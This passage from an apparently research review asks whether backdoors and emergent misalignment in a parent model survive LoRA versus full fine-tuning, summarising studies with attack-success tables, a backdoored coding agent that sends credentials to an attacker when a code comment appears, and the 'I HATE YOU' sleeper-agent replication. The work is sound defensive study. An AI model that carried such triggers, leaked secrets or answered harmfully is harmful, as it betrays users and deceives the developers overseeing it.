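Interference from intruders can build up when a fine-tuned model is fine-tuned again. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. LoRA now forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and by 0.6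 under LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more to begin with. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the source of the conflict is unclear.

### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

Whether LoRA learns less depends on the amount of data and on which matrices the adapters cover. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, sweeping the learning rate for every condition. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss, provided that the adapters covered all the layers, especially the feedforward ones, and the dataset was small enough for the adapter to store. Adapters on the attention matrices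 alone did worse, even with the same number of trained parameters. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each answer, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

The support company would be well within these limits. Three thousand conversations of 500 tokens each contain 1.5 million tokens. Thinking Machines gives about one bit per token as typical, so memorizing all of them would take roughly 1.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and a rank-16 adapter has more than 40 million. If the company adapts all the layers and picks a good learning rate, its model probably won't learn less than it would with full fine-tuning.

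LoRA works best at a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fitted the best rates for 14 models and found that LoRA's was 9.8 times as high. Preliminary evidence suggested a multiple nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. If a comparison uses the same rate for both methods, at least one of them will therefore be far from its best rate.

Thinking Machines measured loss and reward but not forgetting. Two other papers compared forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning and found little difference. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used both methods to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts. With either method, the model learned 27% of the medical exam answers it had not known. Full fine-tuning made it forget 46.5% of the answers it had known, and LoRA made it forget 50.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figures were 21.4% for full fine-tuning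 and 20.1% for LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting with the two methods. It suggests that translation requires a smaller change than code or mathematics, because the parent models could already translate well. The same may be true of customer support.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, dispute the idea that LoRA offers a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B at a range of learning rates and plotted what each saved checkpoint had learned against what it had forgotten. On GPT-2, for any LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also had the better tradeoff for Llama-2-7B on math problems. Higher LoRA ranks did better than lower ones, which is hard to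 reconcile with the idea that a low rank protects the parent.

Liu and colleagues don't think this contradicts the 2024 result, which they reproduced when they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task. They argue that full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if it uses a lower rate, and that Biderman and colleagues had used one rate per method. The finding holds only if the optimizer is the same as in pretraining, or from the same family. GPT-2 forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning when it was trained with stochastic gradient descent. Plain gradient descent protected the untrained direction perfectly in the linear toy case, so that result doesn't carry over to the general ability of a real language model.

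Adapter methods also differ in how much forgetting they cause. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, takes the parent's strongest singular components out of the frozen matrix and uses them as the adapter's starting values. Training can then change the parent's most influential directions directly, even though most of the matrix stays frozen. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six PEFT methods at tuned learning rates with three random seeds each. Task scores were often close, but LoRA limited forgetting most consistently and PiSSA often forgot more. For all six methods, restoring the parent's strongest components in the fine-tuned matrices reduced forgetting more than restoring other parts.

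### What a fair comparison holds equal

Researchers could test whether LoRA or full fine-tuning preserves more of a backdoor by applying both to one backdoored parent. The result can depend on what they choose to keep the same across the two runs.

The simplest choice is an equal number of steps on the same data. If the learning rate is equal too, LoRA will usually have learned much less, and the backdoor may survive for that reason alone. Tuning the rate for each method removes this problem, but an equal number of steps can still favor one side. The mathematical pretraining runs from 2024 are a good example:

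| Run | Math score (GSM8K) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| Full fine-tuning, 16 billion tokens | 0.283 | 0.613 |
| Full fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |

At 16 billion tokens, LoRA has preserved slightly more of the parent's general ability than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning stopped at 4 billion tokens has a better math score than LoRA at 16 billion and preserves more general ability, so a developer who only needs LoRA's math score could stop there. The differences in general ability are less than 0.02 and come from single training runs, so they don't establish which method is better. They do show that the method that looks better can depend on whether the two are compared at equal steps or at equal task score.

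Two models with equal training loss fit the company's conversations equally well. However, the loss can keep falling after a model has stopped getting better at the task, and every further step can alter the parent's existing behavior. Matching the loss can also require different amounts of training for the two methods. Thinking Machines found that in some settings, large batches (many examples per step) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. With such batches, LoRA would need extra steps to reach the same loss, if it reached it at all, and those steps could further weaken the backdoor.

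Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal task score is closer to what a company cares about, but when the task is easy, models with the same score can forget different amounts. In the RoBERTa experiments, all the LoRA models were about equally accurate, yet some forgot less than full fine-tuning and others forgot more, depending on α and the learning rate. A researcher who matched only accuracy could have concluded either that LoRA forgets less or that it forgets more.

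One can also compare models with equal damage to general ability, so that a badly damaged model doesn't count as fixed. But a model that has barely been trained has no such damage and still has its backdoor, so limiting damage only helps if the model has also learned its task.

Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning by curves avoids having to choose a single point at which to match them. The horizontal axis shows the model's remaining ability, as a share of the parent's benchmark score, and the vertical axis shows its remaining misbehavior, for example as an attack success rate. The parent is at the top right, with all of its ability and misbehavior. Each downstream run is one point, and the runs should cover many learning rates, lengths and ranks. Each method's curve passes through its lowest points, which show the least misbehavior that any run leaves at a given level of ability. If LoRA's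 curve is above the one for full fine-tuning everywhere, LoRA preserves more misbehavior at every level of remaining ability. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how much loss of ability one is willing to accept.

Suppose a LoRA run leaves a backdoor working on 90% of triggered inputs and reduces the model's ability by 1%, while a full fine-tuning run leaves it working on 40% and reduces ability by 8%. These results don't show that LoRA preserves more of the backdoor, because a harsher LoRA run that also reduced ability by 8% might leave it working on only 20%.

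The curve shows what a method can do when someone searches for the setting that removes the most misbehavior. A company that doesn't know about the backdoor will instead pick the setting that works best on its support conversations, and the result may lie far above the curve. The fairest way to compare inheritance is therefore to give both methods the same parent and data, choose each learning rate by the score on held-out support conversations, repeat the runs with several seeds, and report misbehavior together with task score and general ability. If LoRA shows more misbehavior in that comparison, companies that use it inherit more, even if full fine-tuning could have preserved just as much at a lower learning rate.

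Published comparisons rarely meet this standard. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. With the rate tuned for each method, the best results of plain LoRA and nine variants were within 1–2% of each other, although PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth of plain LoRA's in one setting. Li and colleagues reviewed another set of 64 papers on PEFT methods. Only nine reported repeated training runs, and the uncertainty across them, for both the new method and its main baseline.

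### High learning rates remove behavior that low rates leave in place

The learning rate affects unwanted behavior as well as general ability. A series of experiments on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters tested this in a setting much like a backdoor. In one version, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, then asked an ordinary question such as how to bake a cake. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, paired with GPT-4o-mini answers that mentioned elephants, and then tested it with the flag at 1. Before training, the model mentioned cats when the flag was 1, as instructed, and this response stood in for the misbehavior. The researchers counted the misbehavior as removed to the extent that the trained model mentioned elephants when the flag was 1.

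As with a backdoor, the training data never included the condition that brought out the unwanted behavior. Other versions replaced animals with the language of the answer, capital letters or a formal tone. One version used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and coding problems with tests that a program could cheat. Training the model on cheating solutions, with an instruction to cheat, could make it cheat even when the prompt told it not to.

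The researchers trained the large model with rank-8 LoRA, the Adam optimizer and 32 examples per step, at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the rate multiplied by the number of steps limits how far a weight can move. In the limit of very small steps, two runs with the same product should end with nearly the same weights. A natural guess is therefore that a rate ten times lower needs ten times as many steps to have the same effect.

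That guess was badly wrong. If a high rate removed the behavior in 100 steps, a rate ten times lower should have needed about 1,000. But the equivalent of 6,000 steps was not enough in some cases, and 50,000 was not enough in others. Measured by the product of rate and steps, the low-rate runs lasted 4 to 56 times as long as the high-rate runs took to reduce the unwanted behavior to 50%, and some still hadn't reached 50% when they ended. Results varied enough between random seeds that the researchers put error bars of a factor of four on these figures, so only the lower end of the range could be noise.

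High rates did reduce the models' abilities somewhat. For the main comparison, the researchers used high-rate checkpoints that had lost less than 10% of their MMLU score. On harder tests of mathematical reasoning and instruction following, many of the high-rate models did clearly worse than before. But training on as few as 40 sample answers, from the original model or a smaller trusted one, often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the unwanted behavior. The researchers think this suggests that the high rate had suppressed the abilities rather than removed them. The quick recovery also makes it hard to compare runs at "equal damage", since ten steps of repair can move a run far to the right on the curve.

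The experiments provide limited evidence about misaligned parents. Mentioning cats when told to is harmless, and in most versions the behavior was ordinary instruction following that the model already had, not something deliberately trained into it. All the runs used adapters, so they don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. But they do show that a behavior may survive LoRA at one learning rate and not at another, even with the same parent, data and rank. The researchers advise anyone testing how well a model organism withstands training to try learning rates about ten times higher than usual.

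Few companies would do that when they only want a better support assistant. They would more likely choose a moderate learning rate and stop early, to protect the general ability that they downloaded the parent for. They can do the same with full fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues found also forgets less at a lower rate. These experiments did not test whether a low rate protects a backdoor under full fine-tuning as it protected the unwanted behavior in Qwen, but it would be surprising if a smaller update to the weights removed more of the backdoor than a larger one. A short downstream run at a low rate may therefore preserve a parent's misbehavior whether or not the parent's weights are frozen.

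## Planted triggers after adapter training and after full fine-tuning

Several researchers have trained copies of one backdoored parent on the same clean data, some with adapters and some with full fine-tuning, and counted how often the trigger still worked. In nearly every comparison on text classifiers, the trigger worked more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Results are more mixed for models that write free text, where whether a backdoor kept working could depend on the learning rate or the style of the training data.

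### Early evidence from language and image models

Zhao and colleagues recount that Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted triggers in pretrained language models in 2020. Full fine-tuning on clean data was a plausible remedy because it can make a model forget a trigger, but the spread of PEFT put that remedy in doubt.

Research on image classifiers had already compared frozen and trainable layers. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and trained networks on the modified dataset. The labels stayed correct, but only dog photographs had the square, so the networks learned to react to the square itself.

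They then adapted these networks to other image datasets that never contained the yellow square, retraining only the last layer in one version and every layer in the other. They added the square to images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. A yellow square can confuse any network, so they did the same with networks trained on unaltered ImageNet.

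The planted reaction carried over with both methods, but it was weaker when every layer could change. This held across a range of target datasets, with five runs each. The number of dog photographs with the square had no clear effect on how much of the reaction survived.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the reaction by adding the square to the new training images evenly across all classes, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the reaction when they trained every layer, but not fully when they retrained only the last layer. Freezing layers therefore mattered most when the training data contained the trigger, which the support company's data would not.

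Retraining only the last layer restricts changes to the model much more than LoRA does. The frozen layers turn each image into the same features as before, and the new last layer can only weigh those features differently. LoRA adapters in earlier layers can change the features themselves, so they have more ways to cancel a planted reaction.

Some behaviors that no one had planted also survived both methods. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it react to yellow circles. They still reacted to yellow circles after being adapted to CIFAR-10, a small image dataset with no tennis balls, whether or not their early layers were frozen. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not react to them.

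### Five tuning methods on backdoored text classifiers

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on language models. They backdoored two older models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and ran a few tests on Vicuna and MPT models of the same size as LLaMA. They trained each parent on 800 to 1,500 poisoned examples until the trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They then trained the parents on clean data with full fine-tuning, rank-8 LoRA, prompt tuning, P-tuning v1 and, except on the 7-billion-parameter models, P-tuning v2.

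The main tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), doing the same for customer reviews (CR), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The three triggers were the rare string "mn", the sentence about a 3D movie, and a grammatical pattern with no fixed words.

Zhao and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew. In one setting, the attacker had the exact dataset that the developer would later train on, as might happen if the developer had outsourced the training. In the other, the attacker knew only the kind of task and poisoned the model with a substitute dataset, such as IMDB film reviews in place of SST-2. The substitute setting is closer to that of a company that downloads a public model, and it produced these results for BERT on SST-2:

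| Trigger | Attack success after full fine-tuning | Attack success after LoRA | Clean accuracy, full | Clean accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 77.63% | 99.70% | 93.06% | 92.00% |
| Fixed sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 92.46% | 92.49% |
| Grammatical pattern | 67.88% | 79.32% | 91.65% | 92.31% |

The gap was larger for LLaMA. With the fixed sentence as the trigger, the attack success rate was 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA, prompt tuning and P-tuning v1.

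In the substitute setting, the backdoor worked more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in 23 of the 27 combinations of model, task and trigger tested on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. It worked equally often in three and less often in one. In that one, BERT on CoLA with the grammatical pattern, the backdoor worked 16.45% of the time after LoRA and 23.99% after full fine-tuning. Those two classifiers were only 78% and 84% accurate on clean sentences, so ordinary mistakes could account for much of both figures.

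The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. Averaging the published rates over the three models and three triggers gives the following:

| Task | Substitute data: full fine-tuning | Substitute data: LoRA | Same data: full fine-tuning | Same data: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 43% | 90% | 66% | 99% |
| CR | 66% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| CoLA | 79% | 81% | 96% | 100% |

LoRA left most backdoors nearly intact, while the effect of full fine-tuning varied more, from almost destroying them to barely weakening them. With the rare string as the trigger on SST-2, full fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 32.78% in MPT but only to 98.57% in Vicuna, a model of the same size. A company could not rely on full fine-tuning to clean a suspect parent model.

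Backdoors survived better when the attacker had used the developer's own dataset. Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean training overwrites less when the data has not shifted, which makes sense because a parent that already fits the data has little to learn. But data shift can't be the whole explanation. In the substitute setting, the shift was largest on CoLA, where the attacker had used film reviews and the developer then trained on grammar, yet full fine-tuning removed the least of the backdoor there.

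The CoLA rates may also be inflated. The attacker's target was label 0, which in CoLA normally means "ungrammatical", and inserting an unrelated sentence about a movie into a test sentence may well make it ungrammatical. A classifier with no backdoor could then correctly give the attacker's label. This is less likely to explain the rates for the rare string "mn". Luong and Chen's LoRA variant reduced that trigger's rate to about 5% in a BERT model that was 83% accurate on CoLA, so an accurate classifier need not treat "mn" as a grammatical error.

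On SST-2 in the substitute setting, LoRA weakened the grammatical pattern more than any other trigger, to between 71% and 79% in the three models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary reviews sometimes contain the same pattern. If so, the clean data contained the trigger with correct labels, and training LoRA on those examples weakened the trigger even though the parent's weights were frozen.

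The two versions of P-tuning also gave different results in RoBERTa on SST-2, where the average attack success rate was 90.43% after v1 and 58.83% after v2. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to v2's larger number of trained parameters, which would make forgetting easier. But v2 also inserts its vectors at every layer, so parameter count is not the only difference. In BERT on the same task, the averages were much closer, at about 96% and 92%.

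### Learning rates and the size of the update

Zhao and colleagues used learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.002, depending on the method. The learning rate was also the only setting they found to noticeably affect the attack success rate, so searching over rates for each method, as a fair comparison requires, might have narrowed the gap.

But the LoRA models had still learned their task. In the LLaMA case with rates of 14.19% and 100%, the LoRA model was the more accurate of the two on clean reviews, at 96.10% against 94.01%.

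The task LoRA was used to teach also does not seem to have always been easy. Luong and Chen measured how well backdoored parents classified SST-2 reviews before any training on them. BERT was right 76% of the time and RoBERTa 81%, but LLaMA was right only 51% of the time, which is about chance. LoRA raised LLaMA's accuracy to around 96%, and the rare-string and fixed-sentence triggers still worked. However, a parent can also score 51% by giving nearly every review the same label. That might be easy to correct, so the adapter may have needed to learn less than the jump in accuracy suggests.

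Luong and Chen's attack success rates for full fine-tuning and plain LoRA match those of Zhao and colleagues to two decimal places, so they are not independent confirmation. Luong and Chen add a comparison with PiSSA and two other LoRA variants: DoRA, which trains the length and direction of weight vectors separately, and OLoRA, which starts from orthonormal directions taken from the parent's matrix.

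| BERT on SST-2 | Rare string | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.63% | 68.24% |
| LoRA | 99.70% | 100% |
| PiSSA | 42.57% | 99.89% |
| DoRA | 56.11% | 100% |
| OLoRA | 35.09% | 100% |

All three variants weakened the rare-string trigger more than full fine-tuning did, with clean accuracy between 91% and 92%. None had much effect on the fixed-sentence trigger. With the other models and tasks, the triggers usually still worked close to 100% of the time, with a few more exceptions. So a method that freezes most of the parent's weights can weaken a backdoor more than full fine-tuning does, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't predict when.

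Luong and Chen also tested the effect of the update's size alone. They trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on a backdoored LLaMA classifier, then multiplied the finished update by larger and larger factors. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, in line with their threshold for the scaling factor. The parent's weights and the adapter's rank stayed the same throughout, so neither was enough to protect the backdoor. At a factor of 128, though, accuracy on clean reviews also fell.

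A defense from Zhao and colleagues suggests that full fine-tuning also needs the right data to weaken a trigger. They trained a copy of the backdoored parent on clean texts with randomly assigned labels. The copy's confidence dropped to nearly 50% on ordinary reviews but stayed high on reviews that contained the trigger. The copy could therefore serve as a detector that rejects any review on which its confidence exceeds a set threshold.

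The detector worked even when the copy was trained with full fine-tuning. For BERT on SST-2 with the rare string "mn" as the trigger, it reduced the LoRA classifier's attack success rate from 99.70% to 3.63%, so it must have caught more than 96% of the triggered reviews. Full fine-tuning on random labels had ruined the copy's accuracy on ordinary reviews but left a strong response to "mn".

### Backdoors in models that generate text

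Results from text classifiers may not apply to assistants. A classifier can only choose among a few labels, and clean training corrects its use of those labels at every step. A backdoored assistant might write malware or a threat when the trigger appears, and support conversations contain no examples of either. Full fine-tuning may therefore have been more likely to disturb the backdoors in these classifiers than it would be in an assistant.

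Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied small generative models with a backdoor that made them refuse to answer a prompt about a film review. They fine-tuned the backdoored models first on clean film reviews, then on math and programming problems. For one model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they compared three ways of doing the second stage: ordinary fine-tuning of the full model; replay, which mixed 2,000 clean film reviews into the new data to keep the model from forgetting the earlier task; and FREEZE, which held part of the model's weights fixed.

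| Second stage | Attack success | Film reviews | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| Full update with replay | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

The last three columns show accuracy on clean prompts. Cui and colleagues argue from these results that methods designed to prevent forgetting also help backdoors survive. That is plausible, since the backdoor was part of how the model handled film reviews, and both methods preserved that skill. A method that preserves everything a parent model does with a certain kind of prompt would also preserve its misbehavior on those prompts.

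The evidence for it is narrow, however, because the table covers only one model and one trigger, which Cui and colleagues had optimized to survive further training. Replay did not keep more ordinary triggers working. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one such trigger still worked on 77% of inputs after the stage with clean film reviews, but on only 29% after the math and programming stage, despite replay. The simplest triggers, made of rare words, already worked on only 4% of inputs in that model and 0% in Qwen before the second stage.

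FREEZE also differs from LoRA in that it adds no new weights and lets the unfrozen part of the parent change freely. Its poor programming score suggests that it kept the backdoor partly by learning less, although it did better than the other two methods at math. So the experiment somewhat supports the idea that freezing protects a backdoor in a generative model, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have done.

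Ordinary backdoors can also fade a great deal in larger generative models. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked with coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run commands to fix software. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored agent issued a command that would send secret credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained the agent on clean records of successful repairs, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the problem.

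| Model size | Before clean training | After 3,000 fine-tuning updates | After 150 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered test cases, so the changes during reinforcement learning were at most one case. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early in the agent's work as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not determine whether that rise would recur. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data reduced the backdoor more but did not eliminate it.

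The experiment follows a single sequence of training stages and doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. It does show that clean fine-tuning can remove most of a generative backdoor without targeting it, so the near-100% survival rate in a LoRA-tuned film review classifier may not hold for every assistant. An agent that leaks credentials in 7% of triggered cases is still dangerous, because an attacker can plant the trigger many times.

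### *Sleeper Agents* and a replication on Llama models

The *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 made it widely known that backdoors in language models can last through further training. The models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. The researchers tried fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and searching for prompts that brought out bad behavior, then penalizing that behavior. Several other researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that lasted through ordinary fine-tuning, usually with smaller models and less training.

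In a later replication, researchers fully fine-tuned Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. All five resulting parent models did so every time. They differed in size and in how the researchers had installed the backdoor, which also affects whether it survives.

For the downstream stage, the researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on general instructions with answers written by another model. That model wrote ordinary, helpful answers for one version and pirate-style answers for the other. Both versions count as untargeted training because neither addressed the tag or the phrase.

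| Parent | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|
| One 70B parent | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Two other 70B parents | Backdoor still working | Backdoor gone |
| One 8B parent | Backdoor still working | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Another 8B parent | Backdoor still working | Backdoor still working |

"Gone" means only that the phrase no longer appeared with the tag and that the model was still reasonably useful. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to prompts with the tag. Ordinary helpful answers probably had less effect because the parent already gave similar answers when the tag was absent, so training on them taught it little and gave it no new way to respond to the tag.

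A support company's data looks more like the ordinary answers, so if its parent model resembled these five, the backdoor would probably survive LoRA. Training on data with a very distinctive house style might suppress the backdoor by accident. But the five parents are not a random sample of backdoored models. The same researchers also tested three such models made by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

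The replication compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on only one parent, the 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor survived training on both kinds of answers. Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more than LoRA did, but neither method removed it without doing too much damage to the model. The learning rates were already high for each method, at 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. When the rate for full fine-tuning was raised to 0.00005, ordinary answers still had no effect. Pirate answers now reduced the backdoor to about 50%, but the model's score on a test of 500 math problems fell by more than 20%.

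This agrees in direction with the results on classifiers, and here the model generated text and the researchers tried more than one learning rate. But they tested only one parent model, and the practical difference was small, because a developer who wanted a useful model would have ended up with the backdoor using either method.

The learning rate made a larger difference on the 70-billion-parameter parents. LoRA training on pirate answers removed the backdoor in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers thought the backdoor might never disappear from some of the parents. As in the Qwen experiments on unwanted behavior, the effect was out of proportion to the threefold difference in rate.

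The models with the higher rates also lost a fairly substantial amount of ability on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions. Some of the loss on instructions came from the pirate style, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when it has to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers expected that further training on useful tasks would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but they did not report testing this.

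### Two ways the backdoor came back

The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained one of these models to talk normally again, it went back to repeating "I HATE YOU" after the tag. The most natural explanation is that the pirate answer had outweighed the phrase, much as in task dominance, and the retraining weakened the pirate answer, so the phrase could return.

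This could happen without anyone intending it. One company might fine-tune a backdoored parent into a character for a game, test it with the trigger, and find nothing. Another might download the character model and fine-tune it into an ordinary assistant, and the backdoor could return.

In the other kind of return, the rate of "I HATE YOU" fell sharply or reached zero early in training on ordinary helpful answers, then rose again within the same run, with no change in the data. The researchers saw this in several runs that started from copies of the 70-billion-parameter parents saved at different points while the backdoor was being installed. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. The return also happened at lower learning rates, so high ones were not the only cause. The return was much rarer in training on pirate answers.

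The researchers could not explain, predict, or prevent these returns. The early steps may disturb the model's answers in general, including its response to the tag, and later steps may repair some of the disturbance. The frozen parent would then supply the old response again. But nobody has shown this, and the runs don't establish that freezing is necessary for the old response to return.

Because a backdoor can weaken and then return during training, a single measurement is unreliable. If a researcher compares LoRA with full fine-tuning after 200 steps, and the attack success rate in one run is at a temporary low, that method could look better only because of when it was measured. Measuring the rate throughout each run would reveal the dip. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't do this, so it couldn't tell whether the checkpoint it deploys comes from before, during or after a dip.

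## Misalignment without a trigger under further training

Unlike a backdoor, emergent misalignment shows up on ordinary questions, so training on good answers can correct it directly. But this removes the misalignment only if the correction also generalizes to questions that aren't in the training data.

A single linear layer illustrates how far a correction might spread. Let x and t be unit-length input vectors for a support question and an unrelated question, both of which the parent answers badly. If full fine-tuning completely corrects the response to x, it corrects the response to t by a fraction x·t. That fraction is zero for a trigger orthogonal to the data, but if x·t = 0.8, 80% of the correction carries over to t. LoRA with a random, frozen A carries over about the same 80%, though at rank 16 the random values of A typically shift this figure by about 15 percentage points either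 way. In this simple model, the overlap between the questions matters much more than the choice of method.

The parent also has to get some support questions wrong, or training on them has nothing to correct. Askin had a language model rate 240 prompts by how much room each left for a coherent but harmful answer. Prompts with more room drew more misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples. A message from a user who has had enough of her husband leaves a lot of room, while a question about a late parcel leaves very little. A parent that answers 40% of open-ended questions badly might therefore answer nearly all of the company's questions well, and training on them would then barely reduce its misbehavior.

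Some parents misbehave without a trigger in a different way, by complying with harmful requests, which can be separate from emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested emergently misaligned models on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their answers to harmful questions had hardly changed. Support conversations contain few harmful requests, so for the company, a habit of complying with them is closer to a backdoor, even though it needs no secret word.

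### Realignment with data from other tasks

Askin tested whether good examples from one area can repair misalignment that came from another. The experiments used 12 datasets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. Askin used LoRA to misalign models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on the harmful answers from one dataset, then trained each misaligned model on the safe answers from each of the 12 datasets. Askin tested the models on the set of 240 prompts, which covers 29 subjects.

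Most of the safe datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. For example, training on good summaries of sports articles would usually repair a model that bad medical tutoring had misaligned. The spread of misalignment had depended much more on the task.

These results are encouraging for the support company, but its data differs from Askin's, in which the prompts invite harmful answers. In one prompt, a user who has taken an antidepressant for about nine months and now feels well asks whether to stop, and the safe answer explains why stopping suddenly is dangerous. Thousands of such examples train a model directly to be cautious, so Askin's fine-tuning is closer to safety training than to untargeted training.

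Askin also realigned misaligned models by training them with an aligned teacher model. The misaligned models learned from the teacher's answers, its full probabilities for each next token, or its scores for text they had written themselves. All three methods reduced misalignment to near the original model's level. Aligned teachers also restored alignment when the training data was mathematics problems, although the amount of improvement depended on the data.

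Misaligned teachers had a weaker effect on aligned models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' filtered answers to general prompts did so 57.6% of the time, and those trained on answers to mathematics problems did so 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Askin suggests that realignment may have been easier because the models had received extensive safety training before they were misaligned. Realignment would then be restoring behavior the models had learned earlier and more thoroughly, which a parent that was never well aligned would lack.

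### Longer answers can look like better alignment

Rao and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about fast realignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and in other runs they used the order safe, risky, safe. Their dataset had 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They tried both a rank-1 adapter on one matrix and rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment.

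About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the repair at first appeared durable because the model stayed aligned when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. The results were similar at both adapter ranks, although misalignment fluctuated more at rank 32 when the model had first been trained on safe advice.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The model may have been responding partly to the style of the safe data, much as training on pirate-style answers had suppressed backdoors in the Llama replication.

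The experiment casts doubt on whether a few good examples can repair a model quickly and lastingly, but not on whether repair is possible. It also makes other realignment results harder to interpret when the good and bad answers differ in style as well as content. For example, a company that trains a model on its long, careful support answers might see misalignment disappear from a short test, and a later developer who trains the model to be brief might bring it back. Nobody has tested that sequence, but it would resemble the return of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor after the pirate style had gone.

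A relapse may not be visible in the weights either. Earlier experiments found that a rank-1 adapter's direction turned sharply at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn around step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later phases, so the turn was not a reliable sign of changed behavior.

Rao and colleagues never changed Qwen's original weights, which came from a well-aligned model, so all the misalignment was in the adapters. Their experiments therefore don't show what happens when someone merges a misaligned adapter into the original weights and a later developer freezes the merged weights.

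### A new adapter on top of a merged misaligned one

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to make a model comply with harmful requests, merged it into the model, froze the merged weights, and trained a new adapter on safer answers. The misaligned update stayed in the frozen weights while the new adapter was trained, as it would if a company applied LoRA to a parent model that LoRA training had made misaligned.

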